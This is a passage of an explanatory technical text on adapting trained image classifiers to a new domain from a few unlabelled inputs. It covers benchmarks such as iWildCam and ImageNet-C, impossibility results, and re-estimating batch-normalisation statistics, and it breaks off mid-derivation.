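# Test-time adaptation to a new domain from a few unlabelled samples

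## The task: a trained model, a new domain and a handful of unlabelled inputs

Test-time adaptation changes a trained machine-learning model at deployment, using unlabelled inputs from the new domain. Developers use it because a model trained on data from some cameras, hospitals or regions often loses accuracy on data from others. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, date the field's beginnings to around 2020. One branch of the research uses only a dozen to a few dozen inputs from the new domain.

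Wildlife monitoring is a standard example. Ecologists place camera traps, which take a photograph when something warm or moving passes, in forests and grasslands, and use a classifier to identify the species in the photographs. The iWildCam dataset in *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) contains 203,029 such photographs from 323 cameras. A standard classifier had a macro F1 score of 47.0 out of 100 on new photographs from the cameras in its training set and 31.0 on photographs from other cameras. (Macro F1 gives rare species as much weight as common ones.) Sites differ in light, camera angle, background and vegetation, and in which animals live there.

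Suppose an ecologist installs a camera at a new site and collects the first dozen pictures, all unlabelled. These pictures might improve the classifier on everything the camera takes afterwards, because they show what the site looks like, but they are a small sample. iWildCam has 182 classes, so twelve pictures leave at least 170 of them unrepresented. About 35% of the images contain no animal. The cameras also shoot in bursts, so a real first dozen might show a single agouti, or only grass. Published experiments use easier samples. Wu, Chi and colleagues (2023) use the new camera to motivate the task in *Test-Time Domain Adaptation by Learning Domain-Aware Batch Normalization*, but they drew their 12 images at random from the camera's whole collection.

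### The task in symbols

Liang, He and Tan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, define a domain as a joint distribution $p(x,y)$ over inputs $x$ and labels $y$. In practice a domain is a set of data gathered under the same conditions, such as one camera's photographs or one hospital's slides. Training uses several source domains, each a set of labelled pairs $(x,y)$, and produces a model $f$ with parameters $\theta$. At deployment comes a target domain that played no part in training. From it the adaptation procedure $h$ receives a support set $S=\{x_1,\dots,x_k\}$, without labels, and computes new parameters:

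$$\theta' = h(S,\theta)$$

The adapted model $f(x;\theta')$ then classifies the inputs from that domain. The evaluator, who has the labels, compares the adapted model's score with that of the unadapted model $f(x;\theta)$. Some methods instead leave $\theta$ unchanged and use $S$ to compute a prompt, which consists of extra vectors or words fed into the frozen model to steer its output.

*Meta-DMoE* (Zhong, Chi and colleagues, 2022) defined the task in roughly this form, and *Adapting to Distribution Shift by Visual Domain Prompt Generation* (Chi, Gu and colleagues, 2024) calls it few-shot test-time domain adaptation. *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Chi, Gu and colleagues, 2025) states the conditions. All domains share the same classes, but the distribution differs between any source domain and any target domain. The source data are unavailable after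 training, and adaptation happens once per target domain.

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) gives practical reasons for adapting a model without its source data. A developer may ship the model without these data to save bandwidth, protect privacy or protect a business. Even if the data are available, reprocessing them at deployment may take too much computation.

Assuming a shared set of classes is more restrictive than it looks, because a classifier has no output for a species missing from its training set. Koh and colleagues deleted every test image of such a species from iWildCam. Even when the classes are the same, their frequencies may differ from site to site. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes but the relation from input to label $p(y|x)$ stays the same. In a label shift, the class frequencies $p(y)$ change but each class looks as it did before.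 A new camera brings some of both, because its lighting and its mix of animals are different. According to Xiao and Snoek, the large majority of methods address covariate shift.

### When the model adapts, and what "few" means

In the camera example, the model adapts once, and the ecologist uses the adapted model for all of that camera's pictures. Zhong and colleagues adapted on 24 images per camera for iWildCam, and on 64 or 75 images per domain for four other datasets. Wu and colleagues used 12 for iWildCam and 32 elsewhere, and Chi and colleagues used 16 in their 2024 paper. "Few" here therefore means between 12 and 75 inputs for the whole deployment. If those inputs are unrepresentative, the effects last, because the model is not adapted again.

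In online adaptation, inputs arrive in a stream of batches. The model adapts on each batch while predicting on it, and the changes carry over to the next. Tent, an early and influential online method, used batches of 64 images for the large ImageNet dataset and 128 for smaller ones. *Enhancing Test Time Adaptation with Few-shot Guidance* (Luo, Xin and colleagues, 2024) gives 128 as the typical batch size. "Few" describes only the size of each batch, and the total number of inputs can be very large. For example, one pass over ImageNet's 50,000 validation images in batches of 64 makes 782 updates.

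A model can also adapt to a single input, predict on it and then return to its original parameters. Liang and colleagues treat this as the smallest case of what they call test-time batch adaptation, where the predictions for each batch don't depend on those for any other. Resetting keeps errors from accumulating, but it also discards whatever each picture revealed about the site. The survey *Source-Free Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) notes that methods which need a batch cannot handle inputs arriving one at a time, and that the two single-image methods it covers cannot handle large shifts.

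Results from these protocols should not be compared directly, because by the end of a test camera's stream an online method has adapted on every image in it, while an adapt-once method has used only a dozen. The name a paper uses does not reliably identify its protocol. Wu and colleagues use "test-time domain adaptation" for adapting on 12 or 32 images, while Liang and colleagues use it for adapting on the entire target set, over several passes, before the first prediction. The adapt-once protocol fits none of the three cases in Liang and colleagues' survey, because it adapts on one small batch, as batch adaptation does, but then keeps the adapted model.

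### Neighbouring problems

Domain generalisation trains a model on source domains and aims to make it work on new ones without changing it after training. Unsupervised domain adaptation trains on labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs together, so the developer needs the target data in advance and must retrain for each new target. Source-free domain adaptation doesn't need the source data, but it does need a large unlabelled set from the target domain. The ecologist would have to wait for a new camera to collect that many images, perhaps for a long time, given that the median camera in iWildCam contributed 194.

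Labels change the problem more than any of this. Luo and colleagues use "few-shot test time adaptation" to mean that the developer has $k$ labelled images of every class from the target domain. For iWildCam, even $k=1$ would require 182 labelled photographs from the new site, including some of animals that may not live there. Where such labels exist, they can help considerably. On OfficeHome, a benchmark of everyday objects, fine-tuning on one labelled image per class beat Tent.

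### The parts of a classifier that matter here

Most image classifiers have two parts. A feature extractor turns the input into a vector of numbers, its features, and a final layer turns the features into one score per class, the logits. The softmax function converts logits $\ell$ into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{\ell_c}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

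Inside the feature extractor, normalisation layers keep the numbers in a steady range. Batch normalisation treats each channel of the features, $F$, separately:

$$F' = \gamma\,\frac{F-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

The mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ are the normalisation statistics, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The scale $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$ are the affine parameters, learned in training. During training, the layer computes $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from the current batch and keeps a running average of each. At deployment it normally uses these averages, which describe the source domains. Suppose a channel has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 on the source data, and mean 3 at the new site. After standardisation with the stored values, the new site's features centre on 2 instead of 0, and later layers receive values outside their usual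 range.

Layer normalisation, the common choice in transformer networks, computes the mean and variance across the features of a single input. Group normalisation computes them within groups of that input's channels. Neither stores statistics from the source data, so there are none to re-estimate, but a method can adjust the affine parameters of both.

The usual way to adjust parameters is a gradient step. A loss $L$ is a number that is lower the better the model meets some objective, and its gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The step moves the parameters a short distance the other way:

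$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta L(S;\theta)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the parameters move. In ordinary training, the loss $L$ compares predictions with labels, but at test time it has to be computed from the inputs alone, for example from how spread out the predicted probabilities are, or from how far the features lie from those of another network. Zhong and colleagues take one such gradient step per target domain. Methods also differ in which parameters they update. Tent updates only $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which make up less than 1% of the model's parameters.

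Several later methods start from CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on a web-scale collection of captioned images so that a picture and its caption have nearby vectors in a shared space. It can classify images "zero-shot", meaning without training on the dataset in question. The user writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a [class]", and the text encoder turns each phrase into a vector. The predicted class is the one whose vector is closest to the image's. The text vectors serve as the final layer, and their scaled similarities to the image vector serve as logits.

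Zero-shot CLIP's performance depends heavily on the dataset. In tests that Chi and colleagues published in 2024, it averaged 57.1% accuracy on DomainNet, a benchmark of drawings and photographs, with the bare class name as the phrase. A conventional network trained on the source domains reached 40.9%. On iWildCam, the conventional network did better, with a macro F1 of 31.0 against CLIP's 1.0.

### The test beds

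WILDS is a collection of ten datasets, and five of its image datasets recur in this literature. Koh and colleagues report the scores below for standard training without adaptation. The "familiar" column gives the score when the training data include the same or comparable domains, and the "new" column gives the score on the official test set.

| Dataset | Input and prediction | Domain | Metric | Familiar | New |
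|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | photograph; one of 182 classes | camera | macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | patch of lymph-node tissue; tumour or none | hospital | accuracy (%) | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| RxRx1 | microscope image of cells; one of 1,139 genetic treatments | laboratory run | accuracy (%) | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| FMoW | satellite image; one of 62 land uses | year and region | accuracy in the worst region (%) | 48.6 | 32.3 |
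| PovertyMap | satellite image; index of household wealth | country, urban or rural | correlation with surveys, the lower of urban and rural | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class. A class's F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are right, and recall $R$ is the share of the class's images that the model finds. A classifier that always answered "empty", the largest class in iWildCam, would be right on 34% of the whole dataset, but its macro F1 over the 182 classes would be about 0.3 out of 100. Accuracy alone would mislead ecologists because they care most about the rare species.

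The gaps in the table don't measure the effect of the shift alone, since a new hospital's slides may also be harder to classify. For Camelyon17, Koh and colleagues checked this by moving one slide from the test hospital into the training set. Accuracy on that hospital's other nine slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so much of the loss does come from the shift. Camelyon17 also has only one test hospital, and accuracy there had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across training runs that differed only in their random seed, so a gain of two or three points is weak evidence that an adaptation method works.

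The shifts in all five WILDS datasets are natural, arising from differences between real cameras, hospitals, laboratory runs, years and countries. DomainNet holds about 569,000 images in 345 classes and six styles (clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs and sketches). Experimenters train on five styles, test on the sixth, and report accuracy for each of the six combinations. These shifts are harder to classify as natural. People made the images and no program distorted them, but few deployed classifiers will go from photographs to infographics. Koh and colleagues make a similar complaint about a benchmark that goes from cartoons to photographs.

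ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C are synthetic datasets. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created ImageNet-C in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* by applying 15 programmed corruptions, including Gaussian noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, to the ImageNet validation images at five levels of severity. This gives 75 corrupted versions of each photograph, across 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10-C was made the same way from 10,000 small images in ten classes.

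Their metric, mean corruption error, is the average of 15 ratios, one for each corruption. Each ratio is the model's error summed over the five severities, divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network. A standard ResNet-50 scores 76.7, which means that its error is on average about three quarters of AlexNet's, not that it misclassifies 76.7% of images. Wang and colleagues instead report plain error rates, and their CIFAR-10-C figures cover only the highest severity, so numbers from different papers may not be comparable even on the same benchmark.

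Corrupting an image changes neither its label nor the class frequencies, so these benchmarks test almost pure covariate shift. This suits controlled experiments but omits the part of the camera problem that comes from different animals. Success on these benchmarks may not carry over to natural shifts. Koh and colleagues cite a method that improved robustness on a standard vision dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images.

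## What unlabelled inputs can and cannot reveal about a new domain

The first photographs from a new camera show how bright the site is, which way the camera points and how much of each frame is grass, but they don't come with labels for the animals. To use these pictures to improve its predicted labels, an adaptation method relies on an assumption about how inputs and labels are related at the new site. Unlabelled pictures alone cannot confirm that assumption, however many there are.

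Suppose two target domains, A and B, have two classes and the same distribution of inputs $p(x)$, but every input has the opposite label in B from the one it has in A. Unlabelled support sets from A and B then have the same distribution, so an adaptation method produces the same models with the same probabilities for both. Each model is wrong in B on exactly the inputs it gets right in A, so its two error rates add up to 100%. *Certifying Whether to Adapt* (Ariq, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) uses an extreme version, in which every label is 0 in one target and 1 in the other, to prove that no procedure that uses only inputs can usefully bound how far the input-to-label relation has shifted.

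Nobody expects a new camera to swap the names of the animals, but that expectation comes from knowing about cameras and animals. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) expresses such knowledge as a probability distribution over the domains that a learner might meet. For each input, the best possible learner picks the label with the highest probability given the data $s$, and its error is

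$$1-\mathbb{E}_x\big[\max_y \rho(y\mid x,s)\big]$$

where $\rho$ is that probability. If A and B are equally plausible, the error is 50%. If B has a probability of 1%, the error is 1%, and all of the improvement comes from the prior knowledge.

### Which assumptions are enough

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied a learner with better resources than a test-time method has: a labelled source sample and an unlabelled target sample, each of any size. They considered three assumptions. One is covariate shift, where $p(y|x)$ is the same in both domains. Another is that the two input distributions are close, as measured by

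$$d = 2\sup_A |p_S(A)-p_T(A)|$$

where $A$ ranges over the regions on which two classifiers from some class $H$ disagree. The remaining one is that a single classifier in $H$ does well on both domains, so that $\lambda=\min_h[\mathrm{err}_S(h)+\mathrm{err}_T(h)]$ is small.

Earlier work by Ben-David and others had shown that a classifier's error changes little between domains if the two input distributions are close (small $d$) and some classifier in $H$ does well on both domains (small $\lambda$), because $|\mathrm{err}_T(h)-\mathrm{err}_S(h)|\le\lambda+d$ for every $h$ in $H$. That guarantee already covers a model trained on the source data and never adapted, so it gives no reason to adapt.

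The 2010 theorems show that covariate shift cannot replace either of the other two assumptions. If one of them is missing, for every learner and all sample sizes there is a target labelling on which the learner has at least a 50% chance of an error rate of 50% or more. In the construction for the case without a joint classifier, the source inputs lie at the odd multiples of a tiny step along a line, all with label 0, and the target inputs lie at the even multiples. The points interleave so finely that no interval holds noticeably more of one kind than the other. But no point occurs in both domains, so covariate shift holds whether the target labels are all 0 or all 1, and the learner cannot tell which labelling is correct.

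The same is true of photographs, since two cameras never take the same picture pixel for pixel. The covariate shift assumption helps in practice only if we also assume that similar inputs mostly have the same label, and use features that measure similarity in the right way.

Ben-David and colleagues also built two tasks with the same unlabelled inputs, where adapting helps in one and hurts in the other. Inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the classifier is a threshold that outputs 1 below it and 0 above. In both tasks, the source label is 1 up to 0.7, 0 from there to 0.9, and 1 again above 0.9. The best threshold for the source is 0.7, with 10% error. All target inputs lie above 0.9. A learner that reweights the source examples to resemble the target inputs moves the threshold to about 1 and so labels nearly all target inputs 1. This cuts the target error from 100% to nearly zero if their true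 label is 1, but raises it from zero to nearly 100% if their true label is 0.

Even favourable assumptions may demand enormous samples. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, assumed covariate shift and a great deal of prior knowledge about the target task, so much that one labelled target example would settle the rest. They also required the source to cover the target well: each input is at least half as likely in the source as in the target. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), they proved that a learner still cannot guarantee error $\varepsilon$ with failure probability $\delta$ if its source and target samples together number fewer than

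$$\sqrt{(1-2(\varepsilon+\delta))\,|X|}$$

where $|X|$ is the number of possible inputs. For black-and-white images of 8 by 8 pixels, with $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, this comes to more than three billion. These are worst cases, and real images have far more structure than the proof allows for.

### When a domain's inputs determine its labels

With many source domains, a method can assume that domains are random draws from a population of domains, much as an ecologist might treat camera sites as draws from all the places where people put cameras. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017) make this assumption in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, which extends a method Blanchard and two co-authors published in 2011. Their classifier $f(p_X,x)$ takes both the input $x$ and the domain's input distribution $p_X$.

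Blanchard and colleagues prove a positive result for populations of domains in which $p(y|x)=F(p_X)$ for some fixed function $F$. Two domains with the same input distribution then always have the same labelling, which rules out pairs like A and B. Under this condition, the best $f$ is as accurate in almost every domain as the best possible classifier built with labels from that domain.

They tested the method on artificial domains that meet the condition. Each domain is an ellipse full of points, tilted at a random angle within a 90-degree range, and its long axis separates the two classes. A classifier trained on the pooled source domains did no better than guessing. With 256 labelled points per domain, the classifier that also received the input distribution had an error of 23.8% after training on 16 domains, 7.2% after 64 and 1.3% after 256. With only 8 points per domain, going from 16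 domains to 256 reduced the error only from 36.0% to 31.7%. Learning $F$ therefore required many domains and many points from each. Each test domain had a million unlabelled points, so the experiment shows what the input distribution can reveal, but not how much of that a dozen points would reveal.

On real data, the inputs only partly determined the labelling, and the gains from adaptation were mixed. When sorting blood cells by type, with each patient as a domain, adaptation had an error of 8.7% against 9.5% for pooling, using 20 training patients and 1,024 cells from each. When matching radio signals to satellites with only five labelled examples per training launch, pooling was slightly better, with an error of 7.6% against 7.9%, averaged over tests with four different numbers of launches.

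Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, worked out when a set of inputs $S$ can add anything to the single input $X$ that the model has to classify. Two conditions are necessary. The set must carry information about the domain $E$ that $X$ alone lacks, and the domain must affect the label $Y$ once $X$ is known. In terms of conditional mutual information, which is zero when one variable adds nothing about another:

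$$I(E;S\mid X)>0 \quad\text{and}\quad I(Y;E\mid X)>0$$

On PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, one picture was enough to identify the style almost perfectly, so using a set of pictures did not help. On OfficeHome, one picture was not enough to identify the domain, but even a classifier given the domain's identity did no better than one without it.

The second condition always fails under pure covariate shift, but this result applies to a classifier that has learned $p(y|x)$ correctly for every input. A network trained on clear photographs hasn't learned it for foggy ones, and a correction computed from a batch of foggy photographs can return their features to the range where the network works. The result is therefore consistent with the many reported gains on artificially corrupted images.

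A set of inputs can be good evidence that a domain is new. Müller and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in which each background colour goes with one label in training and the opposite label in the new domain. They used a model that relied on colour, and switched to one that relied on shape when the inputs looked unfamiliar. Accuracy in the new domain was 73.1% when the switch depended on a summary of a set of inputs, and 14.0% when it depended on a single input. The experimenters had supplied the shape model in advance, so the inputs showed only when to use it.

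### One batch mean, two explanations

Suppose a classifier reduces each picture to one number. In the source domains, two equally common classes have values centred on −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. With a threshold at 0, the classifier errs on 2.3% of inputs. At a new site, the average value is 0.8.

The average may have risen from 0 to 0.8 because every value rose by 0.8, for example because the site is brighter. It may also have risen because 90% of the pictures now belong to the upper class, with neither class looking any different, since $0.9\times1+0.1\times(-1)=0.8$. The simplest correction is to subtract 0.8 from every value so that the average is 0 again. A normalisation layer with re-estimated statistics does much the same.

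| What happened at the new site | Error without correction | Error after subtracting 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Every input shifted by 0.8 | 17.2% | 2.3% |
| Class mix changed to 90/10 | 2.3% | 31.0% |

In the second row, the correction puts the threshold just below the centre of the common class and so misclassifies a third of it. The best threshold for this mix is −0.27, on the other side of zero, with an error of 1.2%. More generally, Jhawar and Wang (2026) prove in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* that for two such bell curves, subtracting the domain's true mean always increases the error if only the class mix has changed.

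The two explanations give the same mean, but the shape of the distribution can distinguish them. After a shift, there are two equal humps, at −0.2 and 1.8, with little between them, and the variance is 1.25. With the 90/10 mix, there is a large hump at 1 and a small one at −1, and the variance is 0.61. The share of inputs between 0.3 and 1.3 is 16% in the first case and 58% in the second. Out of 16 inputs, two or three would fall in that range on average after a shift, and about nine after a change of mix. Diagnosing a shift when five or fewer fall there is wrong about 3% of the time in either case.

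Sixteen inputs are enough in this example because it has one feature, two well-separated classes and only two possible explanations, both known exactly. A shift of 0.2 and a 60/40 mix are much harder to tell apart, because they have the same mean and almost the same variance (1.25 and 1.21). The best possible test would need roughly 110 inputs to tell them apart as reliably. But the wrong correction would do less harm, raising the error only from 2.3% to 3.6%. A real network has hundreds of channels and perhaps 182 classes, and real shifts often combine both changes, according to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026).

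Sometimes even the shape of the input distribution doesn't reveal which kind of shift has occurred. Suppose the inputs at the new site follow exactly the distribution of the 90/10 mix. Under label shift, the upper class has become more common, and the best threshold is −0.27. Under covariate shift, values near +1 have become more common, but each value is as likely to belong to the upper class as it was in the source domains, so the best threshold is still 0. Moving the threshold from 0 to −0.27 cuts the error from 2.3% to 1.2% under label shift but raises it to 3.1% under covariate shift. Because the input distribution is the same in both cases, even a million unlabelled pictures could not distinguish them.

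Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use an example of this form to show that no single method can correctly estimate a classifier's accuracy under both kinds of shift. Assuming one particular kind is enough, provided that under covariate shift the target inputs all lie where the source also has inputs. More generally, they prove that the source distribution and the target inputs determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if the assumptions leave just one possible $p_T(y|x)$. Estimating a model's accuracy without target labels is therefore as hard as finding the best model for the target domain.

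### What a small sample adds to the problem

The errors in the table above are for a method that uses the domain's true mean. With only $k$ random inputs, the method has to estimate the mean. The standard error of that estimate is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{k}$, so halving it takes four times as many inputs. In the example with equal classes, the standard error is 0.32 for 12 inputs, 0.28 for 16 and 0.14 for 64.

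If nothing has changed at the new site, subtracting the mean of 16 inputs raises the expected error from 2.3% to 4.0%. If every input has shifted by 0.8, the same procedure lowers it from 17.2% to 4.0%. Jhawar and Wang prove that a single critical shift separates harm from benefit when the classes are balanced. For classes at $\pm\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ it is approximately

$$\delta_c \approx \frac{\sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2}}{\sqrt{k}}$$

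which is 0.28 for 16 inputs here. The developer should leave the model alone for any smaller shift.

Most of this noise comes from chance variation in how many samples each class contributes. Sixteen random draws from two equally common classes split 12 to 4 or more unevenly about 8% of the time. A 12-to-4 split moves the sample mean by 0.5 on average, and a threshold at 0.5 has an error of 8%. The change in the mean looks like a domain shift even though none took place. A class that makes up a tenth of the pictures is missing from 16 random draws 19% of the time. Averaging the new statistics with the stored ones reduces the noise but leaves part of any real shift uncorrected.

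Consecutive pictures are worse than random ones. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, calculate an effective batch size for inputs that depend on one another. If the dependence between inputs $i$ steps apart is at most $\varrho^i$, their bound treats a batch of $B$ inputs as equivalent to $B/C$ independent ones, with

$$C=1+\frac{4\sqrt{\varrho}}{1-\sqrt{\varrho}}$$

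For $\varrho=0.25$, $C$ is 5, so under the bound, sixteen pictures from a burst count as only about three independent ones. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) lists batch size, along with the type and severity of corruption, among the factors that affect how much Tent's updates help or harm in its experiments on CIFAR-10-C.

### When adaptation provably helps

Methods that take gradient steps need a further assumption, because the loss they can compute isn't the one that matters. Entropy minimisation, for example, makes predictions more confident. As *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) points out, this presupposes that confident predictions tend to be more accurate. Zhou and colleagues express the general requirement as a condition on gradients. Let $\psi$ be the loss computed from inputs alone and $\ell$ the loss that requires labels. Then,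 for parameters near those of the trained model,

$$\langle\nabla\psi,\nabla\ell\rangle \;\ge\; \alpha\,\|\nabla\ell\|^2-\zeta$$

If $\alpha$ is positive and $\zeta$ is small, a small step that lowers $\psi$ generally lowers $\ell$ too. Under this condition and some smoothness assumptions, a method that takes one step per batch provably recovers from a shift. It comes within $\epsilon$ of the model that minimises $\psi$ after on the order of $C/(B\alpha^2\epsilon)$ batches, up to a logarithmic factor. When $\zeta=0$, no method that relies on such gradients can improve on this order. Halving $\alpha$ quadruples the number of batches needed, and a larger $\zeta$ limits how small $\epsilon$ can be.

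The theorem concerns a long stream, but it also matters for adapting once. Multiplying the number of batches by the batch size $B$ gives a total of order $C/(\alpha^2\epsilon)$ inputs, which doesn't depend on $B$. Someone with only 16 inputs therefore can't make up for the shortage by changing the batch size, and needs a loss that is better aligned with the labels.

In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, alignment was positive on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, and Tent improved accuracy under all 15 corruptions. When successive inputs were strongly correlated, alignment turned negative and Tent's accuracy collapsed. This is good evidence that alignment is the right quantity to study. But computing $\nabla\ell$ requires labels, so a developer cannot check whether alignment is positive at a new site.

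Ariq and colleagues compute an upper bound on the adapted model's error minus the unadapted model's, and adapt only if the bound is below zero. In artificial problems with two or eight possible inputs and samples of 10,000, their best version accepted the most useful updates in every repetition. On Covertype, a dataset of forest types, it rejected every update, including some that would have raised the error by up to 2.75 percentage points. For image networks, the method accepted no updates because the bound was far too loose; one term alone averaged 45.9 points. The method also needs a limit on how much $p(y|x)$ has changed, which must come from labels or an assumption.

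### The assumptions behind each kind of method

Some papers state their assumptions. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) assumes that the causes of the label keep the same distribution and the same relation to the label, and that only other features of the image change. Other papers leave the reader to infer their assumptions from the algorithm.

| Assumption | Methods that rely on it | What breaks when it fails |
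|---|---|---|
| The target has the same classes as the sources | All methods with a fixed list of classes | The model gives a new species a familiar name, and entropy minimisation can make it more confident of the mistake |
| The input-to-label relation is stable after correction | Re-estimating normalisation statistics; aligning features | The features return to their usual range, but some fall on the wrong side of the decision boundary |
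| The support set has a representative class mix | Re-estimating normalisation statistics; methods that push predictions towards a balance between classes | The method mistakes the mix for a shift, as when the error rises from 2.3% to 31.0% |
| A lower label-free loss means better predictions | Entropy minimisation; tuning a prompt on a single image | Wrong predictions become more confident, and prediction bias can grow |
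| The target is related to the sources | Training in advance to adapt; distilling from several source models; generating a prompt | The method applies a rule learned on the sources to a domain where that rule doesn't hold |
| All inputs come from one domain | Any method that makes one correction for the whole support set | The correction fits a blend of domains and may suit none of them |

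## Re-estimating normalisation statistics

The simplest way to adapt a network with batch normalisation is to replace the mean and variance stored in each normalisation layer with those of the new domain. This requires no loss function or gradient. Most adaptation methods for such networks include this step, and it produces most of their gain, according to *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* (2026).

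In a convolutional network, each image gives a channel a grid of $H$ by $W$ values, one for each position in the picture. From $n$ target images, the layer computes

$$\mu_t=\frac{1}{nHW}\sum_{i,h,w}F_{ihw},\qquad \sigma_t^2=\frac{1}{nHW}\sum_{i,h,w}(F_{ihw}-\mu_t)^2$$

and standardises with these values instead of the stored ones. The scale $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$ keep their trained values. One forward pass is enough. The first layer computes its statistics, standardises its features and passes them on, so the second layer computes its own statistics from features that the first has already corrected, and so on through the network. In the earlier example of a channel whose mean rises from 2 to 3, the standardised features centre on 0 again.

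Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, recomputed the statistics for every test batch. Their ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error of 60.3 on ImageNet-C, compared with the usual 76.7 without adaptation. The benefit levelled off at about 100 images per batch.

Under this protocol, the prediction for one image depends on which other images are in its batch. To test whether this mattered, Nado and colleagues computed the statistics from the first batch of 500 images for each corruption and severity, then used them for all later batches. Performance was only slightly worse. An ecologist could do the same with a new camera, but would have a dozen pictures instead of 500.

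The statistics have to be replaced throughout the network. When Nado and colleagues replaced them only in the last normalisation layer, the model did worse on CIFAR-10-C than with no replacement, presumably because a correction that late cannot undo the distortions built up in earlier layers.

### Mixing old statistics with new

Statistics from a handful of images are noisy. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, therefore keep the source statistics in the calculation, as if they came from $N$ additional images:

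$$w=\frac{n}{N+n},\qquad \bar\mu=(1-w)\,\mu_s+w\,\mu_t,\qquad \bar\sigma^2=(1-w)\,\sigma_s^2+w\,\sigma_t^2$$

Here $w$ is the weight on the target statistics. With $N=0$ this is full replacement, and as $N$ grows it approaches the unadapted model. They split the ImageNet-C images into batches of $n$, adapted a ResNet-50 to each batch and classified that same batch. These are some of the mean corruption errors, where lower is better and the unadapted model scores 76.7:

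| Target images $n$ | $N=1$ | $N=16$ | $N=32$ | $N=128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8 | 71.4 | 72.7 | 75.4 |
| 4 | 81.1 | 67.5 | 67.7 | 72.2 |
| 8 | 71.6 | 65.6 | 65.0 | 69.4 |
| 16 | 66.8 | 64.3 | 63.3 | 66.2 |
| 64 | 63.3 | 62.8 | 62.4 | 61.7 |

Giving a single image half the weight ($n=N=1$) made a ResNet-50 perform worse than AlexNet, a much older network that scores 100 on this metric by definition. Reducing the image's weight to one seventeenth ($N=16$) made the ResNet-50 perform better than it did without adaptation. Without source statistics, it took about eight images to beat the unadapted model.

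Adapting to all 50,000 images of a corruption lowered the score to 62.2. Sixteen images with $N=32$ reached 63.3, which is over nine tenths of that improvement. This is encouraging for someone with a small support set, but the conditions were favourable. Each batch had one kind of corruption at one severity, and the model was tested on the same images that supplied its statistics. Schneider and colleagues also advise users to shuffle the test data so that a batch contains a mixture of classes, but an ecologist can only shuffle the images the camera has already taken.

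Choosing $N$ seems less of a problem, at least among corruptions. For batches of eight, Schneider and colleagues chose $N$ using labelled images with four other corruptions, and the resulting score of 65.0 matches the best in that row of the table.

### The best weight depends on the size of the shift

A short calculation explains why no single mix suits every domain. Suppose that a channel's mean has moved by $D$ from its source value, and that individual inputs have a standard deviation of $s$ around the new mean. With a weight of $w$ on the target estimate, the mixed mean falls short of the true one by $(1-w)D$ on average. Sampling noise adds a variance of $w^2s^2/n$. The expected squared error is the sum

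$$E(w)=(1-w)^2D^2+w^2\,\frac{s^2}{n}$$

Setting the derivative $-2(1-w)D^2+2ws^2/n$ to zero gives the best weight:

$$w^*=\frac{D^2}{D^2+s^2/n}$$

With $n=4$ and $s=1$, $s^2/n=0.25$. If the mean has moved by 2, the best weight is $4/4.25$, or about 0.94. If it has moved by 0.2, the best weight is $0.04/0.29$, or about 0.14. Using 0.94 for the small shift gives an expected squared error of 0.22, more than five times the 0.04 from leaving the statistics unchanged. Using 0.14 for the large shift removes only a quarter of the original squared error of 4.

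The developer doesn't know $D$, but can estimate it as the difference between the sample mean and the stored mean. With four inputs, this estimate has a standard error of 0.5, so an observed difference of 0.5 could easily come from no shift or from a shift of 1.

Real convolutional networks have more to go on than this, because each image contributes many positions to the average. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, a ResNet-50's first normalisation layer pools over 112 by 112 positions and its last over 7 by 7. The positions in one picture resemble each other, though. If any two have an average correlation of $r$, then $P$ positions are worth

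$$m=\frac{P}{1+(P-1)\,r}$$

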